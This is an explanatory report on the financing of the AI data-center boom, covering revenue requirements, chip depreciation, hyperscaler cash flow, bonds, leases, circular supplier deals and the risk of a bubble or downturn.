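The consulting firm Bain assumes that capital spending should be about 25% of revenue, as it has been for cloud companies. In *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI’s scaling trend* (2025), Bain expected annual spending of $500 billion by 2030, which would require $2 trillion of annual revenue, and projected that the industry would fall $800 billion short. A year later, Bain expected annual spending of $1.5 trillion by 2031, which would require $6 trillion of annual revenue, according to *AI needs $6tn a year by 2031* (Dina, 2026).

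Bain expects existing kinds of AI product to bring in $1.2–1.8 trillion of the required revenue. It also expects up to $200 billion from chatbots that carry advertising, $400 billion from self-driving vehicles and industrial automation, and $900 billion from robots and simulations. Even if every source brings in the most Bain expects, $2.7 trillion would have to come from products whose revenue it cannot yet estimate. The requirement depends heavily on the assumption that capital spending is 25% of revenue. If AI companies could sustain 50%, they would need only $3 trillion.

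JPMorgan's figure of $650 billion a year is much lower because it is the revenue that would give investors a 10% annual return. The bank put the cost of the build-out at around $5 trillion. If investors need a return on that whole sum, they would require $500 billion a year. That would leave $150 billion for electricity, staff and replacement chips, which looks like too little.

The economists Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings, who believe AI is a bubble, found in *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (2026) that several recent estimates of the AI revenue companies need are close together. They cite a comparison by Callum Williams of The Economist, in which companies need an additional $2.4–3.0 trillion a year by 2030. Bernstein and Cummings put that at five to six times current AI revenue on the broadest definition, which implies that the industry now earns around $500 billion a year. Revenue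 would have to grow by 50–57% a year for four years to close the gap.

AI companies would need more revenue than the entire global gain if the world gained only as much as Acemoglu expected, but well under half of the gain Briggs expects if Briggs is right.

### How long the chips last

The revenue companies need also depends on how soon they have to replace their servers. Suppose they spend $1 trillion, 65% of it on servers and 35% on buildings that last 20 years. Depreciation on the buildings is $17.5 billion a year. If the servers last six years, they add $108 billion a year, for a total of about $126 billion before electricity, staff and interest. If the servers last only three years, the total rises to about $234 billion.

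The companies disagree about how long servers remain useful. In January 2025, Amazon shortened the useful life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. That same month, Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half years. Later that year, the investor Michael Burry argued that AI chips last only two to three years and that hyperscalers would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Overestimating the useful life of equipment makes profits look higher for a few years, until the company has to write off the equipment early.

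Burry's point is that a chip can stop being worth running while it still works. Cahn made a similar argument in 2024. Nvidia's next chip would offer 2.5 times the performance for 25% more money, so he thought buyers were overestimating what their existing chips would be worth in three or four years. He also expected competition between companies renting out chips to push rental prices down towards the cost of running them.

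So far, shortages have helped keep older chips valuable. In November 2025, Nvidia said that chips it had shipped six years earlier were still in full use. In August 2026, partners at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said that chip prices had fallen and then recovered, which almost never happens, according to 董's *顶尖风投a16z：顶尖人才涌向AI基建，基础设施设计将“推倒重来”*. The partners were launching an AI infrastructure fund, so they had an interest in describing strong demand.

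This is good evidence that three years is too short for chips bought before the shortage. It is weaker evidence about the much larger number bought in 2026, which will be three years old in 2029, when the shortage may be over. Once new chips are easy to buy, a company with a limited power supply may do better to replace old chips that still work, because new ones can do more with the same electricity.

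### What AI earns now

AI revenue is growing quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue rose 103% from a year earlier at Google Cloud and 48% at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year before, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported. But the Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier.

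Adding these figures would count much of the money more than once. If a bank pays Anthropic $100 to use its models, and Anthropic spends $50 of that on computing from AWS, the two companies report $150 of revenue, but the bank has spent only $100. Cloud revenue also includes storage and software that have little to do with AI. Some of the money AI developers pay cloud companies came from those same companies as investment.

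Even Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue figures are not directly comparable, because Anthropic counts sales made through partners in full. Axios reported in October that counting OpenAI's sales the same way would have put its annualized revenue at about $70 billion. Without that adjustment, the two companies together bring in roughly $120 billion a year. That is about a quarter of the $500 billion implied by Bernstein and Cummings' comparison, so the broader figure must include a lot of cloud revenue and AI income at other companies.

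Bernstein and Cummings calculate that in 2025 Anthropic lost $1.76 and OpenAI $1.60 for each dollar of revenue, more than twice Uber's rate of loss in 2016. The two companies' losses have since diverged. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, or about three cents per dollar of revenue, after an operating profit in the previous quarter. OpenAI reportedly had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion. Anthropic's result suggests that an AI developer can come close to covering its costs while growing fast.

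### Whether the buyers gain

AI companies' revenue will last only if their customers find the products worth paying for. Bain reported in 2025 that leading companies had raised their earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization by 10–25% over two years by using AI widely. But it found that most companies were still experimenting and had made only modest gains. The leading companies may have been better run to begin with, and Bain sells advice on adopting AI.

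Covello said that nearly every independent survey had found workers getting less benefit from AI than their executives expected. Neither group is neutral, since executives have a reason to defend their investments and workers may fear for their jobs. Covello blamed part of the shortfall on company data that is too scattered or incomplete for AI to use properly. Lee thought older companies were slow to change how they work, and said he had seen extraordinary productivity gains at young companies built around AI.

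Some buyers are already trying to spend less. Bernstein and Cummings cite large companies, such as AT&T, that are using more open-source models, which are free to download. Running these models still requires computing, but switching to them takes revenue away from Anthropic and OpenAI.

AI could also be very useful without raising its buyers' profits, if competition forces them to pass the savings on to customers. Lee accepted that this could happen, but pointed out that a company refusing to buy AI would have higher costs than its rivals. Businesses may therefore keep paying for AI even if it never makes them more profitable.

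## How the spending is paid for, and whether it is a bubble

AI does not yet earn enough to pay for its own data centers. Until recently, most of the money came from the largest hyperscalers' older businesses, such as advertising, online shopping and office software. These companies now also borrow, rent from joint ventures and sign contracts that commit them to years of spending. Some of their suppliers also help customers pay.

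### Company cash

The four companies still cover their capital spending with cash from their operations, but with little to spare. Fitzgerald puts their combined free cash flow at $62 billion for the twelve months to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. The figure for the twelve months to June was $151 billion. In the third quarter, free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta.

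Alphabet's free cash flow was −$9.1 billion, partly because it paid a European Commission fine and bought inventory for chip systems it plans to sell. Microsoft still had free cash flow of $18.6 billion, 27% less than a year earlier, according to 罗's *Alphabet盘后跌超9% ，三季度营收利润不及预期* (2026). Microsoft's cash capital spending was $6.6 billion less than analysts expected. If it had spent as much as they expected, it would have had about $12 billion left.

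Gibson reports that in August 2026, S&P Global Ratings forecast that free cash flow for the group of four, along with Oracle and SpaceX, would be negative in 2026 and 2027 and would not recover until 2029. S&P's models assume that revenue will grow faster and spending growth will slow in 2028.

Oracle expects to recover sooner, with free cash flow turning positive in the second half of fiscal 2028, which ends in May 2028, and exceeding $30 billion the year after. It also plans to cut capital spending in fiscal 2029 and to raise no more than $20 billion of extra financing before fiscal 2030. The plan depends on revenue growing from about $90 billion in fiscal 2027 to $225 billion in fiscal 2030, or 36% a year.

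### Bonds

The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That equals about two-fifths of the group of four's planned capital spending for the year, though the Bank may count more companies. It is also about 8% of all investment-grade corporate bonds, which rating agencies consider relatively safe. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts the share at 10%, up from less than 1% in 2024, according to Stan's *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (2026).

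Hyperscalers have to repay these bonds whether or not their data centers make money, but they can repay them from their large profits in other businesses. Smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave have more debt and lower profits, so repaying their lenders depends much more directly on demand for AI.

### Leases and joint ventures

A hyperscaler can also have other investors build a data center and then rent it. Meta owns 20% of projects in Louisiana and Texas that Fitzgerald reports will cost $41 billion. Its share of the cost is $8.2 billion, and outside investors provide the other $32.8 billion. Meta will lease the Texas site from 2028 and the Louisiana site from 2029. If it built both itself, the whole $41 billion would count as its capital spending. Under the joint venture, at most $8.2 billion does, and Meta pays for the rest through rent. If the outside investors wanted an 8% annual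 return, for example, the rent would have to include about $2.6 billion a year for them.

Meta still carries some of the risk. According to SoftwareSeni, a technology company's blog, the investment firm Blue Owl Capital owns 80% of the Louisiana project and Meta owns 20%, but Meta has guaranteed up to $28 billion of the site's value. Under a guarantee like this, if the tenant leaves and the property is worth less than the agreed amount, the tenant pays the difference. Meta could therefore lose far more than its 20% stake.

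The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, called such arrangements "shadow borrowing" in March 2026. The joint venture borrows from private credit funds and other investors, then repays them out of the hyperscaler's rent. Economically, this is much like the hyperscaler borrowing the money itself, but most of the debt stays off its books.

Ordinary leases can also be hard to see in company accounts, because a lease does not appear as a debt until it begins. At the end of 2025, Moody's counted $969 billion of future data center rent at the five largest American hyperscalers, including $662 billion for leases that had not yet begun, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026). The total includes payments due over many years at face value, so the equivalent debt today would be smaller.

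### Purchase commitments

Alphabet had $924 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, more than four times its planned capital spending for the year. It had another $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that had not begun. In its November securities filing, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That equals 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate.

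Adding these figures would count some of the same money more than once, because one payment by a customer can support several commitments. Suppose an AI developer agrees to buy $10 billion of computing from a cloud company. To provide it, the cloud company orders $6 billion of chips, and the chip designer orders $2 billion of manufacturing. The three companies report $18 billion of commitments, but the AI developer will pay only $10 billion. If the developer can't pay, the cloud company and the chip designer may still owe their suppliers.

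The cloud company also reports the same $10 billion in its backlog of future revenue. Microsoft's backlog from business customers was $677 billion in September, up 73% in a year but almost unchanged from June.

The Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments now exceed $4 trillion. The companies have not borrowed most of that money. Much of it is probably for equipment and computing they have yet to receive, and they may be able to renegotiate some of the contracts.

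### Suppliers that fund their customers

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer, lends to it or guarantees its obligations, and the customer buys the supplier's products. The IMF examined 14 such deals made since 2023. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) reports that investors provided about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments. According to Stan, those investors were mostly hyperscalers, and a handful of AI companies hold most of the funding and have made most of the commitments.

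In August 2026, for example, Nvidia agreed to provide a guarantee that helps OpenAI lease its Portsmouth campus in Pike County, Ohio, from SB Energy, and in return became the site's only chip supplier (Hess, 2026, *Nvidia swaps credit support for exclusive chip sales*). Nvidia also invested $1.5 billion in SB Energy (Lilly, 2026, *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*). The guarantee is capped at $105 billion and covers the value of the data centers but not OpenAI's rent (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*).

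Nvidia could sell around $170 billion of equipment for the 4.25 GW first phase, at about $40 billion per gigawatt. But the guarantee exposes it to what the IMF calls wrong-way risk, because Nvidia would probably have to pay out only if demand for data centers had collapsed, when its chip sales would be falling too.

A sale can still be real when its financing is circular. OpenAI will use the chips, and a supplier that knows its market may be right to back a customer that banks consider too risky. But sales that depend on a supplier's financing are weaker evidence of demand than sales to customers who pay from their own earnings.

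### Are AI shares overpriced?

People use "bubble" to mean either that share prices are higher than future profits can justify or that companies are building more capacity than customers will pay for. Either can happen without the other. For example, share prices could fall by half while every data center stays full, if investors had expected higher profits than the companies earned.

BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) compared the profit growth that share prices imply with the growth large companies have achieved. For the biggest American companies, the implied growth is well above recent norms, and often above what even fast-growing technology companies have achieved. Investors are also accepting less extra return for the risk of holding shares.

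Lenders are more cautious than shareholders. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, January 2026) pointed out that share prices had run far ahead of prices in debt markets. By June, lenders were charging some AI companies slightly more to borrow. Their caution does not prove that shareholders are wrong, because shareholders' gains have no limit if AI succeeds, while lenders get back at most the loan and interest.

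The main argument against a share bubble is that the leading companies make large profits. Microsoft's operating profit was $45.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 21% from a year earlier. The IMF accepts that profits at the core AI companies have eased the pressure on share prices so far, according to 金融界's *IMF报告称，AI资产调整、主权债收益率急剧上升和网络威胁构成三大突出风险* (2026).

But most of the depreciation on equipment bought in 2026 has yet to reduce those profits. Some of the profits also depend on share prices. Alphabet's net profit fell from $35.0 billion to $26.2 billion in the third quarter, mainly because it lost $8.7 billion on its investments in other companies.

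### Are companies building too much?

Companies might overbuild even if AI is as useful as they hope. *The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, models companies competing for a few dominant positions. Each company invests to improve its own chance of winning, but part of what it gains comes from its rivals, so the industry as a whole invests too much. Using company accounts and disclosed deals, the paper estimates that investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level. If so, a third of the roughly $800 billion that large hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026, or about $270 billion, is excessive.

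That estimate depends on the assumption that a few winners take most of the market. A data center can be full and still cost more than its benefits to society are worth, so the estimate does not mean that a third of data centers will stand empty.

There is currently little sign of idle capacity. Companies report shortages of computing, and cloud revenue is growing quickly. Google Cloud made an operating profit of $11.1 billion on revenue of $30.7 billion in the third quarter, and Amazon expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Microsoft has kept its cash flow positive while spending heavily on AI, though Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) reports that soaring costs are forcing some rivals to rely more on outside investors.

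This is strong evidence against a glut today, but weaker evidence against one in 2028 or 2029, when many of the data centers now under construction will be running. Microsoft's new business orders were 12% lower in the third quarter than a year earlier, which may be a sign of weakening demand or may just reflect unusually large contracts in 2025. Some of the biggest cloud customers are AI developers that pay partly with investors' money. Shortages can also cause overbuilding, as BIS points out, because companies sign long contracts to secure future supply and remain bound by them if demand is lower than expected.

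### Railways and telecoms

The BIS compares the AI boom with the canal and railway manias of the 19th century, the electrification boom of the 1920s and the dotcom boom of the 1990s. Each began with a real technological breakthrough, attracted more money than the returns could justify, and ended in recession. But these are famous busts, so they can't show how often an investment boom ends well. The railway and telecom booms are the closest comparisons, because both left behind expensive infrastructure.

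| | British railways, 1840s | Telecoms, late 1990s | AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Mostly shares, which buyers paid for in installments | Heavy borrowing, including loans from equipment makers | Mostly company cash, with debt growing quickly |
| Life of the assets | Decades | Decades for fiber-optic cable | About six years for servers, decades for buildings |
| Idle capacity | Companies never built many of the planned lines, and some finished lines earned little | Much of the new fiber went unused for years | Little so far |

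The AI boom looks safer than the telecom boom on debt, since its biggest spenders have large profits from other businesses, but that advantage is shrinking as their free cash flow falls. The two booms are more clearly similar in how suppliers support their customers. Lucent and Nortel lent telecom companies money to buy their equipment, and took losses when those customers failed.

One disadvantage of AI spending compared with the telecom boom is that servers don't last as long as fiber. After the telecom bust, other companies could buy fiber cheaply and use it for decades. If demand for AI fell, servers bought in 2026 would lose most of their value before it recovered, although the buildings and power connections would remain useful. One advantage of the chips' short life is that a glut would disappear within several years if companies stopped replacing them.

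### Official warnings

Official assessments became more pessimistic during 2026. In January, Aldasoro and colleagues judged that the risks to financial stability appeared moderate. By June, the BIS was warning of a possible "protracted investment bust." In October, *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026) found that long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements were funding a rising share of the spending.

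In its October report, the IMF named a fall in the price of AI-related assets as one of three main risks to financial markets, along with rising government bond yields and cyberattacks. Vamvakidis and Wu recommend limits on borrowing in the AI sector, including rules on how much banks can lend to it and how much capital they must hold against those loans.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and says this makes stress more likely to spread. But it found that the UK financial system had been resilient. In one week in November, companies in the Nasdaq share index lost more than $4 trillion of market value, according to Morningstar. Prices then partly recovered, and the Bank saw only limited effects on other markets.

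All three institutions present a crash as a risk, not as their forecast.

### How a downturn would spread

A downturn could begin with an AI developer missing its revenue target. If investors refused to provide more money, the developer would have to cancel or renegotiate its computing contracts. Cloud companies would lose revenue they had counted on, and those that had invested in the developer would also lose money on their shares.

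The cloud companies would then order fewer chips and delay new data centers. BIS expects that many of their suppliers would have trouble repaying debts, especially engineering and construction contractors, whose finances are relatively weak. Some hyperscalers could use exit clauses to end their leases. That would leave joint ventures with less rent to repay their lenders and could trigger guarantees like Meta's and Nvidia's.

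Many of those lenders are private credit funds, insurers and pension funds. Investors in some private lending funds have been asking for their money back, and a larger wave of withdrawals could force the funds to sell assets and stop making loans, even to companies that have nothing to do with AI. Banks would also take losses, because they lend to these funds. In a general stress test, the IMF found that the world's banks were resilient overall, but that banks with 22% of global assets would fall below their required capital levels, up from 18% a year earlier.

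Falling share prices would hurt the wider economy more directly. American households hold more of their wealth in shares than they did in the dotcom boom, so they might cut spending more sharply. US companies make up about 64% of a leading global share index, so investors in other countries would lose money too. Hedge funds that had borrowed to buy shares might have to sell government bonds to raise cash, which would push up governments' borrowing costs.

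Economic growth could slow even without a crash. BIS cites estimates that AI investment added about one percentage point to American growth in 2025. That contribution comes from the increase in spending, so it would disappear if spending stopped rising. Governments now have less room to respond than in past downturns, because their debts are already high and interest rates have risen.

If a developer fails while computing is still scarce, the hyperscalers could stop the damage early, because they can rent its capacity to other customers and their profits allow them to absorb large losses. They would be much less able to help if demand fell across the whole industry, because each would have spare capacity of its own.
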